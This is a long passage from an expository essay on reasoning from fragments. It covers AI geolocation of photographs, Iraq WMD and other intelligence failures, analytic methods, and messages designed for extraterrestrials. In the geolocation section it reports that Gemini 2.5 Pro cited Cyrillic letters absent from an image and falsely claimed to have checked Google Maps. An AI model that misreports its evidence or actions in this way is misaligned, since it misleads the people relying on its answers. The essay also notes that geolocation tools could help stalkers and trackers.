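General-purpose AI models that accept pictures, known as vision-language models, now do about as well as these specialised systems, although nobody designed them for the task. They presumably learned it from the enormous number of captioned pictures and travel pages in their training data.

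### How accurate are they?

In June 2025 Bellingcat tested how well AI tools could locate 25 holiday photographs taken by its staff, from every continent. It repeated the test two months later with 24 tools, leaving out five pictures it had published in the meantime. A precise and correct answer scored ten points, and a refusal to guess scored zero. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, which reprints Bellingcat's report, the best tool was Google's AI Mode, which combines a language model with web search. OpenAI's new GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high, the older OpenAI model that had won in June.

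One picture showed a beach hotel in Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many models chose Scheveningen, a Dutch resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk. The test used 20 pictures, so one lucky or unlucky answer can move a tool's average by half a point. It is therefore better for finding typical mistakes than for ranking tools with similar scores. Most of the tools also made something up at least once. The models do the job faster, but somebody still has to check the result. Eliot Higgins, who founded Bellingcat, compared them with an electric whisk (quoted in Willison, 2025).

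GeoBench, run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on pictures from five GeoGuessr maps, including one of cities, one of the countryside and one of photographs uploaded by users. According to the *GeoBench* page, a model gives coordinates and a country for each picture, and earns up to 5,000 points depending on how close its coordinates are to the right place. On a world map, it must be within about 200 metres for full marks. Most models answered 100 pictures on the main map, but some expensive ones answered as few as 20. A model that names the right country for 18 pictures out of 20 might have a true success rate anywhere between about 70 and 97 percent, so small gaps in the ranking mean little.

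Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a much larger test. Researchers gave models 6,000 Flickr photographs to locate without web search or other tools. They had first removed pictures that nobody could place, such as close-ups.

| | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
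| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Top 0.01 percent of GeoGuessr players, on other pictures | 151 km | not given |

Anthropic concluded that its best models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. The last row is a weak basis for that conclusion because the players and the models saw different kinds of pictures. It comes from 458 GeoGuessr matches analysed by the PIGEON researchers, in which players saw Street View scenes, often of plain roads. The models were given Flickr pictures, which are probably easier because Flickr users photograph famous places more often. On the other hand, the players could turn and move around in the scene, while the models had one still image. Some of the Flickr pictures, which are public, could also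 have been in the models' training data, though Anthropic got similar results with pictures from after that data ended.

One photograph showed a pub called the Stags Head. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 associated the name with a better-known pub in New Zealand, and chose Melbourne and Wellington. Mythos 5, a better model, correctly placed the photograph in Cape Town using other clues in the picture and knowledge of a less famous Stags Head.

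A median error of 37 kilometres is impressive for one glance, but it leaves an investigator with much of the search still to do. A circle of that radius contains about 430,000 of the 100-metre squares, so a guess this accurate supplies about 15 of the 34 bits needed.

### Clues that aren't in the picture

Hays and two colleagues at Georgia Tech asked Casapu and two other top GeoGuessr players to locate Street View scenes and write down their reasons. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting 800 lists of reasons for 500 scenes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right country for 91 percent of the scenes, and the players scored 97, 97 and 90 percent. Georgia Tech sums this up as 90 percent for the model and 96 for the players, which leaves out that the third player did slightly worse than the best model. The players' figures seem to come from the 150 scenes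 that all three attempted, while the models were tested on all 500. The players also sometimes used the on-screen compass, which the models didn't have.

The researchers then had a language model score how well each list of reasons agreed with an expert's, from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated only moderately with those of human graders (0.69). Two experts looking at the same scene scored about 57 against each other, because one might mention the poles and the other the soil. The best model on this measure, GPT-4.1, scored 44. For comparison, a language model that was given the country and city but not the picture, and asked for plausible reasons, scored 18. Several small open-weight models that did see the picture scored only 22 to 29.

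Models that explain their answers well don't always locate photographs accurately. GPT-4.1 gave the best reasons but named the right country only 78 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a bus stop in Ukraine, but as evidence it spelled out faint Cyrillic letters that the researchers say were not on the stop. It also said it had confirmed the village by searching Google Maps, which it had no access to.

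Hays thinks that a model recognises the country from many features at once and then looks for evidence to support its answer, some of it real and some made up. This would explain why the invented details so often agree with the correct answer. If the model first made up Cyrillic letters and then reasoned from them, it would fairly often name the wrong country. On this view, the first step is closer to Im2GPS's comparison with millions of pictures than to Casapu's reasoning about signposts. Experts may also recognise a place before they know why. Casapu said that writing down his reasons helped him see why he was making his guesses.

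In an experiment reported in *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model placed a photograph of a street in Columbus, Ohio, and cited the Tiffany and Gucci shopfronts. When the researchers removed the Tiffany shopfront from the image, the model still chose Columbus and cited other features. When they added a plaque commemorating the Cuban poet José Martí, it changed its answer to Coral Gables, Florida. Visible text therefore influences the answer, but the model's explanation isn't a reliable guide to which clues mattered.

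The models' reasons probably fall short of the experts' partly because the models missed tiny details that the experts used, such as yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge in Panama or the faint dashes along the edge of a Norwegian road. Talreja and colleagues suspect that the models lose such details when they process the image. The scoring also penalizes a model for giving a true reason that the expert left out, so made-up reasons aren't the only cause of a low score.

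An investigator can use the model's answer as a suggestion about where to look, but shouldn't count its reasons as extra evidence. If the model would mention Cyrillic letters whenever it placed a picture in Ukraine, the mention has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The investigator has to find the letters in the photograph before counting them as evidence.

### Places with few pictures

Models do best where there are already many pictures online. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, tested ten models on 6,152 street scenes from 123 countries. The best named the country almost every time in North America, Russia and Australia, and all ten did well in the United States and western Europe. Accuracy fell sharply in countries that the models had probably seen less of. The models also did better on cities than on the countryside, and better on streets than on interiors. Gemini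 2.5 Pro's median error was about 4 kilometres for the street scenes, from which the researchers had removed pictures without clear clues, and 150 kilometres for customers' photographs of American restaurants, hotels and parks, many of them taken indoors.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, found a wider gap. They collected puzzles from people who film themselves geolocating pictures. Those from YouTube mostly showed Europe and America, and those from the Chinese site Bilibili mostly showed China. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search came within a kilometre on 66 percent of the YouTube pictures and 6 percent of the Bilibili ones, and within 200 kilometres on 85 and 55 percent. Some of the gap could be because the Bilibili puzzles were harder, as different people had chosen them for different audiences. The percentages also seem to be based on only 96 YouTube pictures and 47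 Bilibili ones.

Tests that use Street View scenes can't show the problem at its worst, because they include only places that Google's cars have visited. The experts in GeoRC even used the look of the camera car and the quality of the camera as clues, which wouldn't help them locate a refugee's phone video. The Rushon district had no Street View images for comparison, so the Bellingcat investigator needed a model of the terrain. AI models and people both have little reference material for many of the places where journalists most need to verify footage.

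### What web search adds

Web search helps a model when a picture contains something it can look up, such as a readable shop name that might occur only once in the world. In the street-level puzzles, where models had to name a street or town, search raised the average score from 21.4 to 22.8 for the Chinese pictures and from 72.2 to 76.9 for the others, a relative gain of about 6.5 percent. The researchers also asked models to choose between four countries for pictures selected to contain no easy clues. Search lowered accuracy slightly on average in this test, and GPT-4o's fell by 13 percent. In one case GPT-4o got the country right without search, but overlooked the trees and the style of fence when it could search.

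*Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities* (2025) reports a larger effect on Street View pictures, where extra tools cut the distance error by up to 30.6 percent, though other combinations gained less.

### Privacy

A photograph can reveal where it was taken even after its owner has removed the coordinates that a phone stores in the file. Mobile networks also record where people go, but anyone can look at a public photograph. KQED quotes Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, who worries that companies could use AI tools that locate photographs to track people's travel, and that governments could use them to check whether people had visited certain countries. Stalkers could use them too. Anthropic argues that people have been protected less by secrecy than by the cost of analysts' time, which AI reduces.

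AI companies could train their models to refuse such requests, but that wouldn't control the open-weight models people run themselves. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to protect the picture. Blurring a sign may not be enough, since a model can use other clues. GeoCloak uses one model to find an important clue in a picture, makes small edits that remove, replace or add a detail, and keeps the version that moves the model's guess furthest.

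On one set of street photographs, this reduced the share of cities that Gemini 2.5 Pro named correctly from 45 to 12 percent, and GPT-5's share from 32 to 9 percent. Adding random noise to the pictures had much less effect on these models. Countries were harder to hide, and GPT-5 still named 83 percent of them correctly, down from 99 percent. The tests covered only models, so they don't show whether the edited pictures would fool a person like Casapu. Protecting one picture also takes more than a minute on a powerful graphics chip.

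The method protects the owner by putting false details into the picture. If such a photograph later became evidence of an attack or a protest, those details could also mislead an investigator.

### The record

| | Burial in Tajikistan, 2022 | Aircraft at Heathrow | Flickr photographs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | A short video and one photograph | One photograph and the time of posting | One photograph at a time, without coordinates |
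| Background knowledge | Posts about the area; burial customs; a detailed model of the terrain | Sunset times; pictures of airport terminals | Whatever the model had learned in training |
| Labour or computing | One main investigator comparing many views by hand | A few web searches | One answer per picture from each model |
| Check | Skyline and foreground slope, then disturbed ground in satellite images | The roof of Terminal 2 | Coordinates that Anthropic had hidden from the models |

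## When has inference from fragments gone wrong?

Anthropic could score its models' guesses about Flickr photographs because it knew where people had taken them, but intelligence agencies usually have to act on an estimate long before anyone can check it. In October 2002, the American agencies stated in a joint report, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents. American-led forces invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. It found no stockpiles of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons.

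President George W. Bush set up the WMD Commission, which produced the *Case Study*, to find out what had gone wrong. The commission blamed thin intelligence and poor analysis, and found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But a Department of Energy analyst told the commission that the department hadn't wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme.

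### Tubes for rockets or centrifuges

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminium alloy, and they obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed inside tubes called rotors. The Department of Energy, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought Iraq more likely wanted them for its 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81.

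All the agencies agreed that the tubes could serve as rotors, and the CIA stressed this to policymakers. But tubes of that size and strength could serve as rotors whatever Iraq meant to do with them, so this fact has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The dimensions were much better evidence. They exactly matched those of the tubes in Iraq's existing Nasser 81 rockets, including the wall thickness. An analyst would expect this match if Iraq wanted rockets, but it would be a coincidence if Iraq wanted rotors. If the analyst put the chance of that coincidence at 1 in 50, even starting odds of 10 to 1 in favour of centrifuges would become 5 to 1 in favour of rockets.

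The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official authority on conventional weapons, called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts didn't know the Nasser 81's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had probably copied. The CIA rejected the suggestion in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

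Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA and the Army centre called this a cover story. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before 1991, so the analysts had good reason to consider deception. But if Iraq would have said "rockets" in either case, its statement was not evidence for either explanation. The analysts counted it as evidence for centrifuges. The Commission wrote that their theory had become one that "literally could not be disproved".

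Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, reported in March 2003 that he had no evidence that the tubes Iraq sought were for anything except rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*. The Survey Group agreed after the war, though it was puzzled that Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than its earlier rockets needed. Iraqi sources said engineers had tightened the specifications to try to make the rockets more accurate, and partly because they feared their superiors.

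### A hundred reports from one man

The claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He talked to a foreign intelligence service, which wouldn't let Americans question him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports of what he said.

CIA analysts trusted the source's reports because they were detailed and technically sound, and American contractors confirmed that the design he described would work. But a chemical engineer could also invent a workable design, so this did little to show that he was honest. The number of reports didn't help either, because if he was lying, they were probably all false. Three other sources seemed to support him with one report each. Military intelligence warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator,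 but it never withdrew his report, which reappeared in the October estimate.

Satellite pictures showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile units used. The analysts set this aside and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying the pictures. When searches for the units found nothing, the CIA wrote in a memorandum that this was a sign they were "well hidden". A failed search can never make it more likely that something exists. Even if each search had only one chance in ten of finding the units, ten failures should have cut the odds that they existed to about a third of what they had been.

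In 2003 American investigators interviewed Curveball's former supervisors, who said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret work had begun there. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he couldn't explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports and suspected he had lied to get asylum.

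A representative of the foreign intelligence service privately warned a CIA division chief in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. Officials disagree about how far up the agency the warning went. It never reached Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, who used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

### One soil sample from Khartoum

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. A week later, CBS News' *Sudan Plant* reported that American officials justified the strike by saying that a soil sample secretly taken near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical whose only known use was to make nerve gas. Sudan said the factory made medicines for people and animals.

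The dispute is about both the chemical and the soil sample. The World Socialist Web Site (1998), which opposed the strike, relayed a New York Times report that the agency overseeing the chemical weapons treaty had contradicted the claim that EMPTA had no legitimate use. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, wrote that officials had released almost no details of the analysis, saying only that someone had collected the soil two months before the attack and that a laboratory had tested it a month later.

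One positive test can be weak evidence even if the laboratory is good. Suppose one suspected factory in 100 handles EMPTA, and contamination, mislabelling or a laboratory error gives a false positive one time in 100. After one positive sample, the odds that a factory handles EMPTA are about even. A second positive from separately collected soil would raise them to about 100 to 1. These figures are invented, but the public can't replace them with real ones, because the government described only one sample and didn't say how it had guarded against such errors.

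The factory's owner hired Thomas Tullius, chairman of the chemistry department at Boston University, to oversee new tests. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), his team took samples from 13 places, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole plant. Several laboratories found neither EMPTA nor the substance it breaks down into. This is fairly strong evidence that the factory did not make EMPTA in quantity, but weaker evidence against a small spill or a delivery that passed through. The owner also had a large financial interest in the result.

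Former president Jimmy Carter called for an independent investigation in September 1998. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, rejected the idea and said the government had had "overwhelming grounds" for the strike, according to the Acronym Institute. The American sample may have been genuine, and officials may have had other, secret evidence. But the published evidence doesn't establish that the factory had anything to do with nerve gas.

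### Yellow rain

Around 1980, refugees from Laos described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill. American specialists couldn't match the symptoms to any known weapon. According to the magazine Fungi, Army toxicologist Sharon Watson noticed in July 1981 that the symptoms resembled poisoning by trichothecenes, toxins from moulds that grow on grain. The CIA secretly collected samples from the site of an alleged attack, and a laboratory at the University of Minnesota found three trichothecenes in concentrations and mixtures "not known to occur in nature". Secretary of State Alexander Haig publicly accused the Soviet Union of supplying the weapon.

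The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen, which would be a very poor carrier for poison. The pollen grains were also hollow. Giant Asian honeybees digest the protein inside a grain and leave the shell, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science. To use the spots as a weapon, the Soviet Union would have had to import tons of digested pollen from South-East Asia and then send it back. Scientific American's *Yellow Rain* (1985) describes the material as indistinguishable from the droppings of local honeybees.

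The government's specialists had compared different kinds of weapon but had not considered bees, so even a careful comparison of the symptoms could only have led them to the best-fitting wrong answer. They also had no good measure of how much toxin to expect without an attack. The claim that the toxin was "not known to occur in nature" depended on where people had looked. Meselson's team found that toxin levels on leaves with yellow spots were not significantly higher than on other plants in the region. On those figures, finding toxin on a spotted leaf was hardly evidence of an attack.

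The yellow spots came from bees, but that doesn't establish what each refugee saw. Meselson attributed the illnesses to natural diseases, though the spots are not evidence for that.

### Estimates on top of estimates

The Iraq estimate also had a fault known as layering, which wouldn't have shown up in any single piece of evidence. A Senate committee wrote that the agencies had built on earlier assessments "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*.

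The chemical weapons estimate shows how this happened. Analysts saw vehicles moving at ammunition depots in satellite pictures from 2002 and judged that the vehicles were moving chemical weapons. From this they concluded that Iraq had made much of its stock in the past year. Suppose an analyst in this position reasons that the vehicles are carrying munitions, that the munitions are chemical, that they are new, that the factory that made them is still working, and that it will go on producing. If each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is

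0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

The conclusion is therefore probably wrong. But if each analyst treats the previous step as a fact, the last analyst will report the conclusion as 80 percent likely.

The first step was also weaker than it looked because the agencies had more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts didn't know how much it had grown. If a satellite photographs a depot twice as often, analysts will see roughly twice as much activity there even if the actual level of activity hasn't changed.

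Doubts also disappeared when analysts applied conclusions about one subject to another. One senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons. Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds, because they thought a country hiding one kind was probably hiding the other. His reports were unreliable, but they made the agencies more confident about chemical weapons too.

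### Why a wrong key shows itself

Codebreakers also reason through long chains of guesses, many of them much less than 80 percent likely. They can do this because a wrong key almost always gives gibberish, so a bad guess only wastes some time.

An intelligence estimate has no such check. "The tubes are for centrifuges" and "the tubes are for rockets" are both sensible sentences, and an analyst could write a persuasive report around either. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) points out that an analyst can do meticulous work and be completely wrong, or careless work and be right. Codebreakers also learned within hours or days whether their methods worked. An analyst who gets few answers, years late, can't easily tell whether a method is good or was just lucky.

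Codebreakers can tell that a decryption is wrong when it produces gibberish, but only if the text is long enough. This check doesn't cover what the plaintext means. At Jutland, the Admiralty misjudged what a correctly identified call sign meant. A wrong reading of Linear A may not produce gibberish either, because nobody knows what the language should look like.

AI models can make the same kind of plausible error. In tests by Talreja and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited Cyrillic letters that weren't on the Ukrainian bus stop, a false reason that sounded as plausible as a true one.

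### Do the remedies work?

The best-known remedy is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, devised. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, then every piece of evidence, and marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well is set aside as useless, and the analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour. Here is how the tubes might have looked:

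| Evidence | If Iraq wanted rotors | If Iraq wanted rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes could serve as rotors | Consistent | Consistent |
| Strong alloy, also common in rockets | Consistent | Consistent |
| Precision too high for most rockets but too low for Iraq's earlier centrifuges | Somewhat inconsistent | Somewhat inconsistent |
| Same dimensions as the Nasser 81 | Inconsistent | Consistent |
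| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | Consistent | Consistent |

Only the fourth row separates the two explanations. The table would have drawn attention to it if someone had looked up the dimensions, but an analyst convinced that Iraq was hiding centrifuges behind a cover story could have marked that row "consistent" too. A table also would not have suggested bees to someone who hadn't thought of them.

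Intelligence agencies recommended ACH for years before anyone tested it much. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave the same probability problem to analysts who had just learned the method and to others from the same cohort who hadn't. The ACH group was slightly less accurate, and its probabilities were less consistent with one another. Karvetski and Mandel then tried a problem closer to real intelligence work, with sources of varying reliability, and found that among 227 participants, those who used ACH were no more consistent than the rest. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an experiment by Whitesmith in which the method did not reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

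According to Dhami et al. (2019), one reason ACH can mislead is that it departs from Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much more likely than others. Suppose one explanation starts at 5 percent and its rival at 95, and the only useful evidence is twice as likely under the first. An analyst who marks this as evidence against the rival will prefer the first explanation, although Bayes' rule gives it only about a 10 percent chance. In the Iraq case, by contrast, analysts relied too heavily on their starting assumptions. The experiments also supplied the possible answers, so they don't test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed.

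The WMD Commission wanted agencies to set up groups licensed to be "troublesome" and argue against the prevailing view, though it warned that this would not fully solve the problem. Dissent alone had not been enough in 2002. The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Those reports came from forged documents. One of them gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome received the papers in October 2002, but the CIA took months to examine them properly. When the UN's nuclear inspectors got copies, they recognised the forgery immediately.

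### The record

| | Aluminium tubes, 2001–03 | Al-Shifa, 1998 | Yellow rain, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | Samples from a seized shipment | One soil sample | Yellow spots on leaves, and refugees' symptoms |
| Background knowledge | Iraq's earlier nuclear deception, but not, for key analysts, the size of its rockets | Secret, apart from the uses of EMPTA | Mould toxins, but not bee droppings or normal toxin levels in the region |
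| Labour or computing | Laboratory and spin tests, and more than a year of argument between agencies | One published test result | Tests at one university laboratory, then fieldwork by Meselson's team |
| Check | The Iraq Survey Group's search after the invasion | Tullius's samples, which leave the dispute open | Comparison with bee droppings and with other plants |

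## Can a message be understood by a reader who shares no culture with its sender?

The analysts in the Iraq case worked with evidence that nobody had produced to inform them, and they suspected that Iraq had produced some of it to mislead them. A sender who wants strangers to understand can choose the content, repeat it, and include ways for the reader to check a guess. Scientists have designed such messages for extraterrestrials, and the United States government has considered how to warn people 10,000 years from now. These readers may have none of the anchors that decipherers rely on, such as a related language or a known place name, so the sender must include one in the message.

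### Teaching a language by radio

In 1960 Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at Utrecht University, published Lincos (short for *lingua cosmica*), a language designed for readers who share no culture with the sender. Its lessons start with arithmetic because a radio transmitter can send an example of a number, such as four pulses for the number four, but can't point at a stone to explain the word "stone".

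Freudenthal (1980), in *Towards a Cosmic Language*, shows how easily such a lesson can go wrong. Suppose the sender transmits four dots, the unknown word POF, two dots, the unknown word RIK, and six dots. The obvious reading is 4 + 2 = 6, but POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", because 4 equals 2 subtracted from 6. Both readings work for any numbers the sender uses, so more examples wouldn't help. Freudenthal's solution was to introduce one unknown word at a time, starting with 4 RIK 4.

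Bassi's *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* gives these lines from the course, with decimal numbers in place of binary ones. The symbols stand for radio signals that are new to the receiver.

```
· · · · = · · · ·               "equals"
· · · · + · · = · · · · · ·     "plus"
4 + 3 > 2 + 3
4 + 13 > 2 + 13
4 + a > 2 + a                   a letter for any number
x+2=7 --> x=5                   "if ... then"
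Dur _____ = Sec 3               the dash lasts three seconds
```

The course names a set, such as the prime numbers, only after showing the receiver numbers that belong to it and numbers that don't. To teach the unit of time, the sender transmits dashes of different lengths, each with a number proportional to its length.

Freudenthal then taught behaviour through short plays in which characters talk about mathematics. In one of them, Ha asks Hb for the x that makes 4x = 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha replies "Mal". Hb tries 1/4 and gets "Mal" again, then tries 5/2 and gets "Ben". After many such scenes, the receiver should work out that "Mal" means "bad" and "Ben" means "good". "Mal" can't simply mean "false", since 10/4 is correct. Ha objects because 10/4 isn't in lowest terms. Human readers recognise this as a schoolteacher's preference, but a reader who had never been to a school like ours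 might find the objection baffling.

In later scenes the characters make promises, play games and try to forget things. Freudenthal estimated that it would take several hundred pages to teach about 200 words, not counting mathematical and logical terms.

According to Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part II* (2026), Freudenthal assumed that his receivers already knew the mathematics and had to learn only the language, the reverse of a teacher's situation. Bassi adds that the receivers would need humanlike mental states, an idea of number similar to ours, and a language that handles context much as ours do. They would also have to interpret a longer pause as a stronger break.

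### A picture in 1,679 bits

On 16 November 1974 the astronomer Frank Drake and his colleagues sent a message from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. It consisted of 1,679 bits, sent as two tones in under three minutes. The only way to write 1,679 as a product of two smaller whole numbers is 23 × 73. A receiver who arranges the bits in 73 rows of 23 and shades the ones gets a picture, while 23 rows of 73 give a jumble.

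To get this far, the receiver must treat the tones as two kinds of square and guess that the length is a clue. Missing a single bit would spoil that clue, because the length would become 1,678, or 2 × 839, which suggests no sensible picture. Drake's team sent the message only once, so the receiver would have no repeat to check the count against.

A receiver who misses the clue could still find the width from the pattern. Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026), in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, scored how simple the message looks at every width from 10 to 100. The raw score was best at 11. After they corrected for the effect of the grid's shape, 23 was best, by a margin that shuffled bits would match at most about once in 200 tries. Unlike them, a stranger would not have known the answer and would have had to decide whether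 to trust the correction. Mahon (2025), in *Local Compositional Complexity*, used a different score that is low for both random noise and plain repetition, and it also picked out the correct shape.

These programs can find the grid, but the receiver needs other knowledge to tell that it contains a drawing of a person. The top row shows the numbers one to ten in binary, and the next gives 1, 6, 7, 8 and 15, which a chemist would recognise as the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus. The rows below show the components of DNA, a double helix, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope. The number 14 beside the figure is its height in units of the message's wavelength, 12.6 centimetres, which makes 1.76 metres. The receiver can measure the wavelength, so the sender didn't have to explain metres.

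The large numbers in the picture, however, have no labels. One is an estimate of the number of links in human DNA, and another is the world's population. Both are about 4.29 billion, and they differ by less than 0.04 percent. A careful reader could reasonably conclude that they measure the same thing.

### Drawings on spacecraft

The plaques on the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft, launched in 1972 and 1973, use hydrogen to define their units of measurement. A hydrogen atom gives off radio waves 21 centimetres long, and the plaque gives the height of the woman drawn on it as 8 of these units, or 168 centimetres. Hydrogen also provides a unit of time, which the designers used to identify 14 pulsars (stars that emit regular pulses) and so show where the Sun is.

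The plaque also shows a man with his hand raised in greeting and an arrow marking the spacecraft's route from Earth. The art historian Ernst Gombrich objected in 1972 that an arrow means direction only to people whose ancestors shot arrows.

The Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, each carry a record of sounds and encoded pictures, with drawings on the cover that explain how to play it. The first picture is a circle, which also appears on the cover, so a reader can check the decoding as a codebreaker checks a key. A reader who gets an oval knows that the proportions are wrong and can correct them before decoding the other pictures.

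### What readers worked out

Before Arecibo, Drake mailed a 551-bit trial message to people who had attended a 1961 meeting on the search for extraterrestrial life. According to Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth’s First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50*, it showed a human, the solar system, and oxygen and carbon atoms. BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact* reports that he sent it to nine people, whom he expected to be better at decoding it than anyone else. Only Bernard Oliver, an engineer, replied. He had seen that the bits formed a picture, and he sent back a coded drawing of a martini glass with an olive in it. The other eight may not have tried. About a year later, an electronics engineer who had found the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers also solved it.

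Frank Drake tested the Arecibo message on the astronomer Carl Sagan, who hadn't seen it before. In *40 Years Ago, Earth Beamed Its First Postcard to the Stars*, Nadia Drake (2014) reports her father's recollection that Sagan quickly understood almost everything except the chemistry. Biochemists understood that part almost immediately. Sagan and the biochemists shared a culture, but their training affected which parts of the message they understood.

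*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) reports the best test of a constructed language. Michael Busch wrote a message of about 75,000 bits in a Lincos-type language, repeated its contents about three times, and removed part of the beginning, as if the receiver had tuned in late. Rachel Reddick, a physicist, then tried to read it, mostly with pencil and paper. She knew only that it wasn't a picture of the usual kind.

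She noticed two blocks of digits that occurred far more often than any others, in almost equal numbers and in a regular order, and worked out that they were opening and closing brackets. Some bracketed statements had the same block on either side of an unknown sign, so that sign probably meant "equals". A similar sign, which always stood between different blocks, meant "does not equal". She then worked through arithmetic, variables and powers.

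She found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. Busch had used numbers that don't depend on anyone's units, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, about 1,836. Once she had recognised these, she could read the descriptions of atoms, the Sun and the planets. The whole job took about 12 hours.

The repetition protected her from mistakes. The decoded text that Busch and Reddick published gives the mathematical constant *e* as 2.78183 instead of 2.71828. Another line correctly gives its square as 7.38906, so even a reader who had never heard of *e* could find the error.

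Reddick had some advantages that an alien wouldn't. She recognised the formulas for hydrogen, oxygen and water and used them as a shortcut, and she already knew what the Sun is made of. Busch and Reddick also gave the message to five undergraduates for at most an hour each. Three identified the brackets, and two of those also identified the signs for "equals" and "does not equal" and the notation for whole numbers.

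In April 2016 the astronomer René Heller posted a pretend alien message of 1,902,341 bits on social media. The bits formed seven pages, with counting and prime numbers before the pictures. Heller received 66 correct solutions by the deadline, about half of them reached independently of hints and answers that others had posted online (Heller, 2017, *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media*).

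Heller had made the task easier by asking six questions, such as how tall the aliens were and how long they lived. From the questions, people could tell what the numbers beside the pictures measured, and he accepts that he hasn't shown they would have guessed this unaided. One participant noticed that the pages were 359 squares wide, and that 359 is the largest prime below 360, the number of degrees in a circle. Heller hadn't intended this link, and his aliens had no reason to divide circles into 360 parts.

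The art project A Sign in Space, led by Daniela de Paulis, gave people less help. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent a signal to Earth, and the organisers published the recordings. ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) reports that an online community of 5,000 people extracted the message from the raw data in ten days. Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli did not find the picture in it until June 2024. They ran the data as a cellular automaton, a program in which each square of a grid changes according to simple rules, and five clusters appeared. According to KVIA, the arrangement lasts about a tenth of a second.

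The Independent's *Remember the ‘alien’ signal sent by Mars orbiter?* explains that the clusters are diagrams of five amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, with blocks of 1, 6, 7 or 8 pixels representing hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The organisers confirmed that they intended amino acids, but they haven't said what the message means, and participants haven't agreed on a meaning. It might be a greeting, a description of the senders' bodies or a recipe. The five correctly drawn molecules are good evidence that the Chaffins found the right picture, but they fit all of these meanings about equally well.

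### Warnings for 10,000 years

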